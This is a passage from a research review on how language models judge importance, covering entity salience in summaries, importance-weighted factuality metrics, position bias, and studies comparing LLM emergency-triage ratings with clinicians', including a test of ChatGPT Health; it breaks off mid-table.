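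They then trained probes, small networks that predict something from a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word). Predictions from probes that read every layer at once had a correlation with the word scores of 0.64 to 0.67 for news and 0.58 to 0.74 for chats. When the researchers probed layers separately, the middle and later ones usually gave the best predictions, and larger models were not consistently easier to predict than smaller ones.

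As a control, Zhou and colleagues trained probes on untrained copies of the models with random weights. Probes on the real models scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher in nDCG@10 on the English texts, and the gap was smaller on the French texts. So the real models carry information about what they will keep, but a good part of a probe's success comes from the text and the probe's own training.

These experiments show that the information is present once a model has read the document, but not whether the model uses it when writing or why those words get priority. A probe might succeed partly by detecting that a word is a name, since names tend to score highly. Settling this would require changing the hidden states and seeing whether the summary changes, which the researchers propose as future work. Because the probes predict the model's own selections, even perfect prediction would not show that a person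 would keep the same words.

### Model families share wording more than content

On the map, models also cluster more by family than by size. The Llama models are near each other, as are the Qwen models. This clustering appears to conflict with the results of Trienes and colleagues, who compared the claims in summaries and found no consistent effect of family.

Both findings can be true, because two summaries can make the same claim in different words. "The drug reduced deaths by a fifth" and "Mortality fell 20% with treatment" report the same result with no words in common. Models from the same developer usually share much of their training, so they are likely to phrase things alike. Similar phrasing raises the word scores as if it were a shared priority, but it has little effect on a comparison of claims.

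The two studies also sampled different sets of models. The word study used four sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama 3 models of neighbouring versions, and one DeepSeek model with no relative in the sample, so grouping its models by family is almost the same as grouping them by generation. In the claim study, models from the same family could come from different generations, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The clusters are also less distinct for chats than for news.

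The most likely explanation is that a model's family affects its wording more than what content it keeps. Zhou and colleagues released their summaries, so anyone could easily check this by splitting them into claims and computing both measures on the same texts.

### Entities that people mention in summaries

Comparing entities avoids much of the problem with wording. An entity is a person, place, object or idea that a text refers to. "Niels Bohr", "the physicist" and "he" can all refer to the same entity.

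In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) call an entity salient if a human-written summary of the document mentions it. They applied this rule to 213 English documents from 12 genres, including fiction, conversations, news and how-to guides. About 7% of the roughly 30,000 entities were salient. Two annotators who matched the summaries to the documents agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. In an earlier study, crowd workers who judged salience directly agreed only about 63% of the time.

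The kappa measures agreement about whether a summary mentions an entity, which is much easier to judge than whether the entity is important. The person who wrote the summary had already decided alone which entities were important. Another writer might have mentioned different ones, and the kappa doesn't measure that disagreement.

By this standard, the models of the time did poorly. GPT-4's summaries mentioned 56% of the salient entities, and 47% of the entities they mentioned were salient. When the prompt named the three salient entities that the document mentions most often, these figures rose only to 65% and 57%. Summaries from BRIO, an older system, mentioned 26% of the salient entities.

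A year later, *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no label with a score from 0 to 5, which counts how many of five summaries mention the entity. In an article about Albert Einstein, all five would presumably mention Einstein, some might mention Bohr, and none would mention Einstein's uncle Jakob. People wrote all five summaries for each of the 24 test documents. For each of the 165 training documents, people wrote one summary and language models wrote the other four, so only the scores for the test documents and a small development set can serve as a human standard.

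The five summaries often differ in which entities they include. Across the dataset, 13.8% of entities appear in at least one summary, but only 2.1% appear in all five.

The researchers then compared two ways of getting salience scores from language models. In the first, a model listed the salient entities and rated each from 1 to 5. In the second, models wrote five one-sentence summaries, and the researchers counted how many mentioned each entity. They counted with either Stanza, a program that links mentions of the same entity, or an ensemble that combines Stanza with other signals. The table gives the correlations with the human scores on the test documents.

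| Method | Spearman's rho | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the document alone | 0.15 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, asked for ratings | 0.22 | 0.17–0.28 |
| GPT-4o, asked for ratings | 0.23 | 0.18–0.28 |
| GPT-4o, asked, with three examples | 0.25 | 0.21–0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, asked for ratings | 0.25 | 0.20–0.31 |
| Model summaries, counted with Stanza | 0.38 | 0.32–0.44 |
| Model summaries, counted with the ensemble | 0.54 | 0.49–0.59 |

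The models' summaries predict what people mention better than the models' ratings do. Trienes and colleagues found the reverse for the strongest models, whose ratings matched the experts better than their summaries did. This may be because models agree better with people who are doing the same task, since the experts in that study gave ratings and the people in this one wrote summaries. Comparing the summaries is also closer to a like-for-like comparison than anything in the previous section, because people and models both wrote single sentences within the same length limit.

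The ensemble's 0.54 comes only partly from the summaries. The researchers trained the ensemble on human-checked matches, and it also uses the type of entity, the genre and the position in the document. Stanza has no such training in salience, so its 0.38 is a safer measure of what the summaries contribute, and it is still higher than the score for any set of ratings. The methods also differ in that a model asked for ratings has to identify the entities itself, and any it leaves out count as 0.

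The ratings do better at the top of the scale. Of the entities that GPT-4o rated 5, 54% appeared in all five human summaries, compared with 24% for the ensemble. However, GPT-4o found only 38% of the entities that appeared in all five summaries, while the ensemble found 76%. GPT-4o's main error was to give 3s and 4s to entities that only one or two people had mentioned. It did better on organizations and animals than on abstract ideas, events and times. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

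### Claims weighted by importance

Most tests of factual accuracy split a model's answer into short claims and report the share that a trusted source supports. Every claim counts equally, so an answer that wrongly says the solar system has nine planets but gets 20 other claims right scores 95%.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it was true. Their main metrics count only the vital claims. Labelling the answer's claims works for errors but not for omissions, because a missing fact isn't in the answer. To measure omissions, they had GPT-4o extract the relevant facts from source documents, label those as vital or okay, and check which of them the answer contained.

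To test the metrics, the researchers had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then produce two altered versions of each answer, one that omitted the most important piece of information and one that made it false. For example, the original answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to has a sentence naming the Apache. One altered version omits that sentence, and the other replaces "Apache" with "Sioux". The table shows the results, in percent, for questions with a single answer.

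| Metric | Original | Key claim missing | Key claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims supported, all | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Claims supported, vital only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Needed facts covered, all | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Needed facts covered, vital only | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers that lack a vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

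A false key claim lowers the ordinary score by 6 points and the vital-only score by 24, mostly because the vital-only score covers fewer claims. The original answers contain about 22 claims on average, of which about four are vital, so one error lowers the ordinary score by roughly 4.5 points and the vital-only score by roughly 23. The labels still matter, because the vital-only score would rarely fall this much if GPT-4o had not labelled the altered claim as vital.

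If the key claim is missing, the share of supported claims hardly changes, because the remaining claims are just as accurate. Only the coverage of needed facts falls, and coverage of vital facts falls by almost half.

The metric that flags any answer with an unsupported vital claim catches 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the originals. Some of those originals may contain real errors, or true claims that the source documents don't cover. Importance labels help much less for open-ended requests, such as writing a short biography. GPT-4o called 11 of the 29 claims in an average answer vital, so one false claim again has little effect on the score, and 87% of the original answers lacked at least one vital fact. Wanner and colleagues point out that there is no agreed order of importance among a person's birthplace, occupation and achievements.

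In this test, GPT-4o wrote the answers, decided which piece of information was most important, altered it and then labelled the claims, so the test mainly shows that its judgments are consistent across these steps. The test does not compare GPT-4o's labels with human judgments. Voorhees introduced the labels "vital" and "okay" in 2003 in a competition for question-answering systems, and later work graded a fact's importance by combining the ratings of several human assessors. Wanner and colleagues expect errors in vital claims to damage users' trust the most, but they leave the exact weights open, since setting them would require evidence about users' preferences.

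Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use graded weights instead. A language model rates each fact in a reference list from 1 to 5, once for its relevance to the question and once for its salience. The researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them to get the weight. Weighted recall is then

(sum of the weights of the facts that the answer covers) / (sum of the weights of all the facts)

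If four facts have weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, an answer that covers only the first has an ordinary recall of 25% and a weighted recall of 50%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and found that they covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. Ordinary recall ranged from 30% to 44% on a benchmark of factual questions, but on biographies the best model reached only 11%. The reference lists may partly explain the low recall, because they probably include details that a sensible short biography would omit. The model that extracted facts from the sources was prompted to find something specific or unusual about the topic and to avoid general statements. Here too a language model judged importance, so it is unclear whether readers would consider the same facts important.

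### Where a passage stands in the document

A passage's position in its document also affects whether a model keeps it. This effect is harder to interpret than the effect of order in a list to be ranked, because list order is usually arbitrary, whereas writers often put important things first, especially in news. For years, few summarization systems could beat copying the first few sentences of an article. A preference for early passages is therefore a bias only if it is stronger than the content justifies, and human summaries of the same documents give some idea of how strong a preference is justified.

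*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares which parts of a source document human and model summaries draw on, by locating each summary's word pairs in the source. It covers six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on ten datasets. In eight of the datasets, the human summaries drew more on the beginning than on later parts, and the models' summaries almost always did so more strongly.

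Some of these models could not read long documents to the end, so the researchers ran a second analysis on only the text that fitted into each model's input. The first and last tenths of that text contributed the most to the summaries and the middle contributed less, a pattern known as a U-shape. Summaries also tended to be worse when the content that people had kept came later. On the five datasets of long documents, the average correlation between that content's position and the summary's overlap with the human one was −0.10 for GPT-3.5 and −0.32 for Mistral 7B.

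Those models date from 2023 and early 2024 and could read between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the figures may not apply to current models. Zhou and colleagues tested somewhat newer models. They computed the average position of the words each model kept, weighted by importance score, on a scale from 0 at the start of the document to 1 at the end. On news, the method that uses only the opening words scored 0.23. The models favored early content less strongly than that method did. Their preference was stronger for news than for chats, and weaker in DeepSeek-V3.1 than in most of the Llama and Qwen models.

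However, an average position can't show whether a model neglects the middle of a document. A model that used only the first and last tenths would score about 0.5, the same as one that used every part equally. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wan and colleagues, who found that summaries of long texts are more faithful to the beginning and end of the source than to the middle.

GPT-4o's entity ratings in Lin and Zeldes also suggest that it favors entities from early in a document. It wrongly rated entities as salient much more often in the first half of a document than in the second. Texts introduce more entities early on, so every kind of error has more chances to occur there, but false positives fell more steeply in the second half than missed entities did.

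Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study of web highlights tested more recent models, but it compared sentences at similar positions, so it cannot show how large the effect of position is.

Tools for scoring summaries can also have a position bias. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia re-evaluated five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets and found them biased against outputs that draw on distant parts of the source. A summary that draws on the whole document could therefore get a lower accuracy score than an equally accurate one that stays close to a single passage.

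## Triage of emergency department patients

Emergency departments have standard scales for rating urgency, while there is no official scale for what belongs in a summary. A nurse or physician rates each arriving patient, and the rating determines how soon the patient receives treatment. These ratings give researchers thousands of judgments of importance that clinicians made in the course of their work. Medical records often also show what happened to the patients afterwards, so researchers can check whether the clinicians were right.

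### How the Emergency Severity Index assigns a level

On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, describe four decisions that the nurse makes in order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention? If so, the patient is level 1.
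2. Is it unsafe for the patient to wait, for example because of a high-risk condition, confusion or severe pain? If so, the patient is level 2.
3. How many resources will the patient need, such as X-rays, laboratory tests, intravenous fluids or a specialist's opinion? A patient who needs none is level 5, and one who needs a single resource is level 4. If the patient needs two or more, the nurse goes on to the last decision.
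4. Are the vital signs (heart rate, breathing and so on) normal? If so, the patient is level 3. If not, the nurse considers level 2.

The third decision is a forecast of how much work the patient will take, and it is the main one separating levels 3, 4 and 5. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) point out in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* that urgency and resource needs do not always go together. Two raters who agree about how ill a patient is can still assign different levels because they expect the patient to need different tests.

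### Seven models and 39,375 patients in Thessaloniki

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of models with clinicians using this scale. It covers 39,375 patients who arrived at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Twenty-five emergency physicians, who receive ESI training every year, had triaged these patients on arrival and consulted a senior colleague when they were unsure.

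The researchers turned each record into an anonymous English description of the patient's age and symptoms, plus the vital signs and level of consciousness if the physician had recorded them. They used the same prompt to ask seven models for an ESI level, a referral to one of 15 destinations in the hospital, and a prediction of whether the patient would be admitted. They used the models' public versions with default settings and did not adapt the prompt to any of them.

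The table shows how well the models' levels matched the physicians'. A negative mean difference means the model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Mean difference in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
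| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

The paper's abstract puts Claude Sonnet 4 level with DeepSeek at the top, but the results table has Gemini 2.5 in second place. A separate test on the patients for whom all three models gave valid answers supports the table, with DeepSeek leading Gemini by 0.015 and Claude by 0.074. This test also addresses a possible unfairness in the main results, from which the researchers discarded 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers as invalid, more than for any other model.

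DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same quadratically weighted kappa, although DeepSeek gave the physicians' exact level far more often. Gemini's kappa could be as high despite its extra misses if those misses were small or if it spread patients more widely over the scale. GPT-5 Instant matched the physicians' exact level nearly as often as Gemini did, but its low kappa means that its levels followed the differences between patients only weakly.

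All seven models tended to over-triage, rating patients as more urgent than the physicians did. Grok's ratings were on average three-quarters of a level too urgent. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average bias but also the lowest agreement with the physicians, which is possible because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. The physicians examined the patients, while the models had only what the physicians wrote down. Nedos and colleagues note that the missing vital signs mostly belonged to clearly mild cases, but think gaps in the records made severity harder to judge. Developers have since released newer versions of these models.

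### Referrals and admissions

The breakdown by clinic covers where to send each patient, not how urgent the case is. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same destination as the physicians for 67.1% of patients, the highest rate among the seven models. The paper reports an F1 score for each destination, which is high only if the model sends most of the patients who belong there and few who don't. Claude scored 0.87 for ophthalmology, 0.85 for pediatrics, 0.81 for ear, nose and throat, 0.74 for cardiology and 0.65 for internal medicine. Some of these choices are easy, since an eye complaint points to ophthalmology and age alone identifies most pediatric patients.

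Two of the 15 destinations, the shock room for the sickest patients and the fast track for minor cases, depend on severity rather than the part of the body affected. Claude scored only 0.19 and 0.24 on these and sent many of the patients to internal medicine instead. It scored 0.02 on orthopedics, but the hospital has no orthopedics department and sees few such patients. Claude was therefore good at recognizing what kind of problem a patient had, but much worse at the two choices that required judging importance.

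The models ranked differently on agreement with physicians about admission. Claude came first, with a plain kappa of about 0.46, while DeepSeek and Gemini reached about 0.37. Claude predicted admission for about 75% of the patients whom the physicians admitted and discharge for about 76% of the others. Qwen predicted admission for more of the admitted patients (79%) but discharge for only 57% of the others. GPT-5 Instant predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the admitted patients, even though its ESI levels leaned slightly toward urgency.

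### How well nurses and physicians agree

The study doesn't report how closely the 25 physicians agreed with each other, so 0.467 can't be compared with the agreement between them. Studies at other hospitals give some idea of how closely people agree. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* (Ganjali, Golmakani and colleagues, 2020) cites a range of 0.46 to 0.91 for agreement between human raters on the ESI. It also reports a weighted kappa of 0.701 between nurses and emergency physicians for 400 adults at a hospital in Mashhad, Iran.

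That figure is probably a different statistic from the one reported for the models in Thessaloniki. The paper's table comparing nurse and physician ratings covers only 370 patients, but its separate totals for each level show that the missing 30 belong in the cell where both raters chose level 3. With that correction, nurse and physician gave the same level to 318 of the 400 patients (79.5%). Plain kappa is then 0.701, and quadratic weighted kappa, which Nedos and colleagues used, is 0.91. The gap between people and models is therefore much larger than the difference between 0.701 and 0.467.

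The paper also gives two accounts of how physicians rated patients. In one passage, the nurse and physician rate each patient at the same time. In another, the physician assigns a level at the end of the visit, knowing which tests the patient needed and how the visit turned out. If the second description is right, the figure measures both how far nurses agreed with physicians and how well they predicted the course of the visit.

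Agreement between clinicians also does not show that they applied the scale correctly. Jordi and colleagues gave 69 nurses at four Swiss hospitals 30 written cases from the ESI handbook, which supplies the right answers. The nurses agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha 0.78) but chose the handbook's level only 59.6% of the time. They rated level 1 cases correctly 42.8% of the time and rated the rest as less urgent than they were. Only one nurse recognized the urgency of a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever. A model that matched these nurses perfectly would also have missed most of the level 1 cases.

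Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues (2024) found much lower agreement in a study from Israel, *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*. Three senior nurses, a senior physician and GPT-4 rated the same 100 patients from their records. The nurses' kappas with the physician were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.28, and GPT-4's was 0.10. GPT-4 put 58 patients at level 2, while the physician put 19 there.

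These nurses disagreed with the physician much less often than the kappas suggest. One of them put 86 patients at level 3 and 14 at level 2. Given the distribution of ratings, she and the physician must have agreed on about 72% of the patients. But with nearly everyone at level 3, chance agreement was 61%, so kappa was only 0.28. In Mashhad, the patients were spread more widely across the levels and chance agreement was 32%, so exact agreement only eight points higher gave a kappa of 0.70.

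| Comparison | Exact agreement | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Mashhad, nurses and physicians | 80% | 0.70 |
| Israel, three nurses and a physician | 63–72% | 0.20–0.30 |
| Israel, GPT-4 and the physician | 40% | 0.10 |
| Thessaloniki, DeepSeek and physicians | 59% | 0.47 |

(The exact agreement for Mashhad and Israel is calculated from the published tables and kappas.)

Because of these differences, a comparison within one hospital is more informative than one between two. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses and two models with the same physicians for 1,505 children in Istanbul. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians better than the nurses did (kappa 0.69 against 0.42), while Grok 3 agreed less well (0.31). Of the 129 children whom the physicians put at level 2, nurses recognized 48, ChatGPT 107 and Grok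 126. But Grok over-triaged 36% of all the children, compared with 9% for ChatGPT and 12% for the nurses. The study excluded injured children and those who came by ambulance, and it had no level 1 cases, so these results cover only the milder part of emergency work.

### Why published kappas range from 0.125 to 0.899

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, report that kappas between models and human raters in earlier triage studies range from 0.125 to 0.899. Model quality explains only part of this variation.

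Some studies use real records and others use written cases, which may be easier because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. A written case can even give away the answer. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated conversations between nurses and patients. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations from real patient data, but its prompt included the ESI level and described how patients at each level behave (for example, a level 1 patient might be unconscious, and a level 5 patient mainly wants reassurance). Adding the conversations to the patient data cut under-triage by 80%, but much of that gain could come from clues to the level that GPT-4.1 wrote into the conversations.

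However, agreement on written cases is not always high. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage* lists two early tests of ChatGPT, on 30 and 50 written cases, and ChatGPT did poorly at assigning triage levels in both.

The raters may also have different information. In Thessaloniki, the physicians saw the patient, while the models read a description. In the Israeli study, the people and the model both worked from the record, which is fairer to the model but further from real triage. The reference standard can be one clinician's rating during a busy shift, the consensus of several experts, or the answer in a handbook. A single clinician's rating is noisier, which limits how closely any model can agree with it.

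Measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* compared senior and junior nurses on a different five-level scale, and the same ratings gave a plain kappa of 0.632 and a weighted kappa of 0.770. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* used that scale too and found a plain kappa of 0.780 between ChatGPT and emergency physicians. That is among the better results for a model, but it comes from only 139 patients, and the 95% interval runs from 0.676 to 0.884.

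### What retrieval adds

Prompting is the remaining source of variation. Wong and Wong isolated one part of it in their own experiment, which tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 real triage notes from a Hong Kong hospital, with and without retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The hospital uses a local five-level scale that sets a target waiting time for each category, from 0 minutes for category 1 to 180 minutes for category 5.

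With retrieval, the model first summarizes the triage note and picks up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong triage guidelines. It then predicts which specialty will treat the patient, and the system uses this prediction and the patient's age group to find similar cases among 3,000 past visits. Finally, the model makes three provisional ratings, one based on the category definitions, one on the guideline sections and one on the past cases, and reconciles them into a single rating. The version without retrieval has the same definitions and a similar reasoning structure, but no guideline sections or past cases.

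Two experienced nurses rated every patient using the same information as the model, and a third settled their disagreements. Retrieval raised the quadratic weighted kappa between the model and this consensus from 0.801 to 0.902, and exact agreement from 54% to 80%. Over-triage across the three bands the hospital uses in practice (immediate, urgent and non-urgent) fell from 28.8% to 12.7%, and under-triage stayed below 2%. Retrieval also raised the kappas of GPT-4o (from 0.778) and Claude 3.7 (from 0.840) to 0.890. The guidelines helped most with critical patients, and the past cases helped most with categories 3 and 4, where most patients fall and the right level is least obvious.

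The two nurses agreed with each other at 0.887, and Wong and Wong conclude that the model with retrieval is about as consistent as an expert. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the model was scored against the nurses' consensus while each nurse was scored against the other. Either nurse would probably score higher than 0.887 against the consensus, having helped to set it.

Retrieval raised the model's kappa by 0.10, but even without it the kappa was 0.33 higher than that of the closely related DeepSeek model in Thessaloniki. A pilot study in the same Hong Kong hospital suggests that the study's methods explain much of this difference. In the pilot, the researchers compared the models with the levels that clinicians gave in routine work, on a random sample of patients, and the kappas were about 0.50 without retrieval and 0.75 with it. In the main study, they replaced the routine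 ratings with the expert consensus and included extra patients from the rare categories, which tends to raise quadratic kappa. They may also have improved the prompts. Together, these changes raised the kappa without retrieval by about 0.30, three times as much as retrieval added in the main study.

### Choosing the more urgent of two patients

An earlier study asked models which of two patients was more urgent instead of asking them to assign levels. Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from 251,401 adult visits to a San Francisco hospital, with 1,000 pairs for each of the ten possible combinations of two different ESI levels. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was given both patients' medical histories, without vital signs, and picked the patient who had been assigned the more urgent level in 89% of pairs. GPT-3.5 did so in 84%. On a subset of 500 pairs, GPT-4 scored 88% and a resident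 physician scored 86%.

These percentages are not comparable with the exact agreement figures above. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right, and ordering two patients does not require judging where one level ends and the next begins. This test also cannot detect the over-triage that later studies found, because a model that rated every patient one level too urgent would still get every pair right.

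The choice of pairs made the task easier still. In six of the ten combinations, the patients were at least two levels apart. GPT-4 was almost always right when one patient was at level 1 and the other at level 4 or 5, but its accuracy was 75% for level 2 against level 3 and 68% for level 4 against level 5. When the researchers weighted the combinations by how often they occur in the hospital, overall accuracy fell to 83%. That figure excludes pairs of patients at the same level, which can be very common. On the day of the Israeli study, the triage nurses put 91 of the 100 patients at level 3, so about 83% of random pairs would have been at the same level.

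Williams and colleagues accept that choosing between two patients is perhaps simpler than assigning a level. But the ESI is a step-by-step procedure, they add, so models trained to follow instructions might do better at assigning levels than at comparing patients. Later results do not support this, at least for GPT-4, which matched the physician's level for only about 40% of patients in Israel. They argue more persuasively that deciding who gets the last resuscitation bed requires comparing patients, so the order of patients matters more than their levels.

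The model had an advantage over the triage nurses because it read the first note by an emergency physician, who may have learned more about the patient after the nurse assigned the triage level.

### The physician's level or the patient's outcome

All of these studies treat a clinician's rating as correct. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, note that there is no generally accepted standard for how urgent a patient really was, so researchers often use death soon after triage or admission to intensive care instead. In their review of 27 studies with 510,777 patients, the index gave a high-urgency level (usually 1 or 2) to about 82% of the patients who died and the same share of those who went to intensive care.

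*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals and estimated that a third of the patients received the wrong triage level. Wong and Wong cite a breakdown in which 28.9% of all visits were over-triaged and 3.3% were under-triaged. Clinicians therefore lean toward over-triage too, and a model that rates patients as more urgent than clinicians do may be adding to it.

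Patient outcomes are also an imperfect standard for judging triage ratings. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may go home the same day because a high rating led to immediate treatment. Judged by death or intensive care, that rating would look like a mistake. A patient can also die of something that nobody could have detected on arrival. Severe pain justifies level 2 but seldom leads to intensive care, and hospital admission depends partly on local habits and free beds. Deaths are also rare, so a study of a few hundred patients will include only a handful.

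The clinician's level is the right standard for measuring whether a model agrees with people, but researchers need outcomes, preferably for the same patients, to tell who was right when they disagree. Wong and Wong collected both levels and outcomes. Of the 226 patients they could follow up, 13 had a life-threatening course, 117 needed hospital admission or substantial treatment, and 96 needed neither. The next table combines the first two groups as "ill" and counts categories 1 to 3 as urgent. The nurses in the table are those who triaged the patients on arrival, not the experts who set the consensus.

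| Rater | Ill patients rated urgent | Low-risk patients rated non-urgent | Harm score per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage nurses | 117 of 130 (90%) | 78 of 96 (81%) | 19.5 |
| Model without retrieval | 122 of 130 (94%) | 66 of 96 (69%) | 20.4 |
| Model with retrieval | 124 of 130 (95%) | 77 of 96 (80%) | 13.7 |

The model with retrieval recognized more of the ill patients than the nurses did, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in harm score between the two could be due to chance. None of the three raters put a patient with a life-threatening course in the non-urgent group, but 13 such patients are too few to show how often any rater would make this most dangerous error.

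The harm score gives 2 points for each patient from the middle group whom the rater called non-urgent and 1 point for each low-risk patient whom the rater called urgent. The model without retrieval did slightly worse than the nurses, with 46 points to their 44. It missed 8 ill patients and raised 30 false alarms, while the nurses missed 13 and raised 18. If a missed patient counted 3 points instead of 2, the model would do slightly better, with 54 points to the nurses' 57. Which of them did better therefore depends on how many false alarms one would accept to avoid missing one ill patient.

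## Advice to the public on how urgent symptoms are

In a hospital, a nurse can overrule a model's rating, but people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home usually do so before any clinician has seen them, so a wrong answer can reach them unchecked. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product whose stated uses include advice on how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test carried out within days of its release. ChatGPT Health failed to direct about half of the emergencies to the emergency department, whereas the models that read hospital records in Thessaloniki mostly erred by rating patients as more urgent than they were.

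### Sixty written cases

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. For each of the 60 vignettes, three physicians on the research team independently chose the right level of care:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
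- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The three physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more than two raters) of 0.90, though they all used guidelines that one of them had compiled. They assigned a single correct urgency level to half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. Testing each vignette in 16 variants produced 960 responses.

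The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one letter even if it would normally have asked a question first, state its confidence, and explain its answer in at most 150 words. The table covers the 30 vignettes that have a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
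| B, weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C, 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D, emergency | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the urgency scale and badly at both ends. For non-urgent cases, 35% of its answers were correct and 65% were too urgent. Press reports seem to disagree because Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, gave the first figure, while Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, gave the second. The paper's abstract is also confusing, because it puts the 35% next to the phrase "most dangerous failures", although it is an accuracy rate.

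Most errors on non-urgent cases were one level too high, and none sent a patient to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of these cases when it had no test results and 34% when it had them. For a patient with a sore throat, adding a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count reduced the rate from 13 in 16 to zero.

### From symptoms to a recommendation

One of the emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the body break down fat into acids called ketones. It needs emergency treatment even when mild, because it can get worse quickly.

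In the vignette, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is very thirsty, urinates often and feels slightly sick, but is alert and can keep down sips of fluid. The version with test results adds a high blood glucose of 320 mg/dL, raised ketones and blood that is slightly too acidic (pH 7.31; normal is 7.35 to 7.45). Potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, are normal.

ChatGPT Health sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 11 of the 16 variants and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in the other five. The study's supplement quotes its explanation for one of those five, which called the potassium and creatinine results reassuring, warned that ketoacidosis can progress, and advised the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. ChatGPT Health identified the right illness and danger but based its recommendation on the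 patient's condition at the time.

When the researchers left out the test results, ChatGPT Health answered all 16 variants correctly. The normal results may have made the case seem less urgent, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested to the journal's referees. But the other emergency, an asthma attack, does not fit this explanation, because ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 13 of 16 variants with test results and 15 of 16 without.

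Test results also had no consistent effect on a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none with normal results. For another, it appeared more often with results. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never triggered it. The paper emphasizes that the banner was less reliable for patients who had a method in mind than for those who did not. Among patients classed as having active suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses for those with a method in mind and 23 of 96 for those without. Within each group, however, every appearance came from a single scenario, so the evidence that the banner was unpredictable is stronger than the evidence that it was worse for patients at higher risk.

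### Comments from friends and relatives

The 16 variants combined four factors, each with two settings. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some messages mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance or a lack of transport. Some reported a comment from someone close to the patient, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. The researchers call this anchoring, because an early opinion can pull later judgments towards it.

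They counted under-triage in vignettes where the single correct level was C or D. For borderline vignettes, where two levels were acceptable, they counted any change from the model's baseline recommendation.

| Factor | Under-triage, clear cases | Changed recommendation, borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
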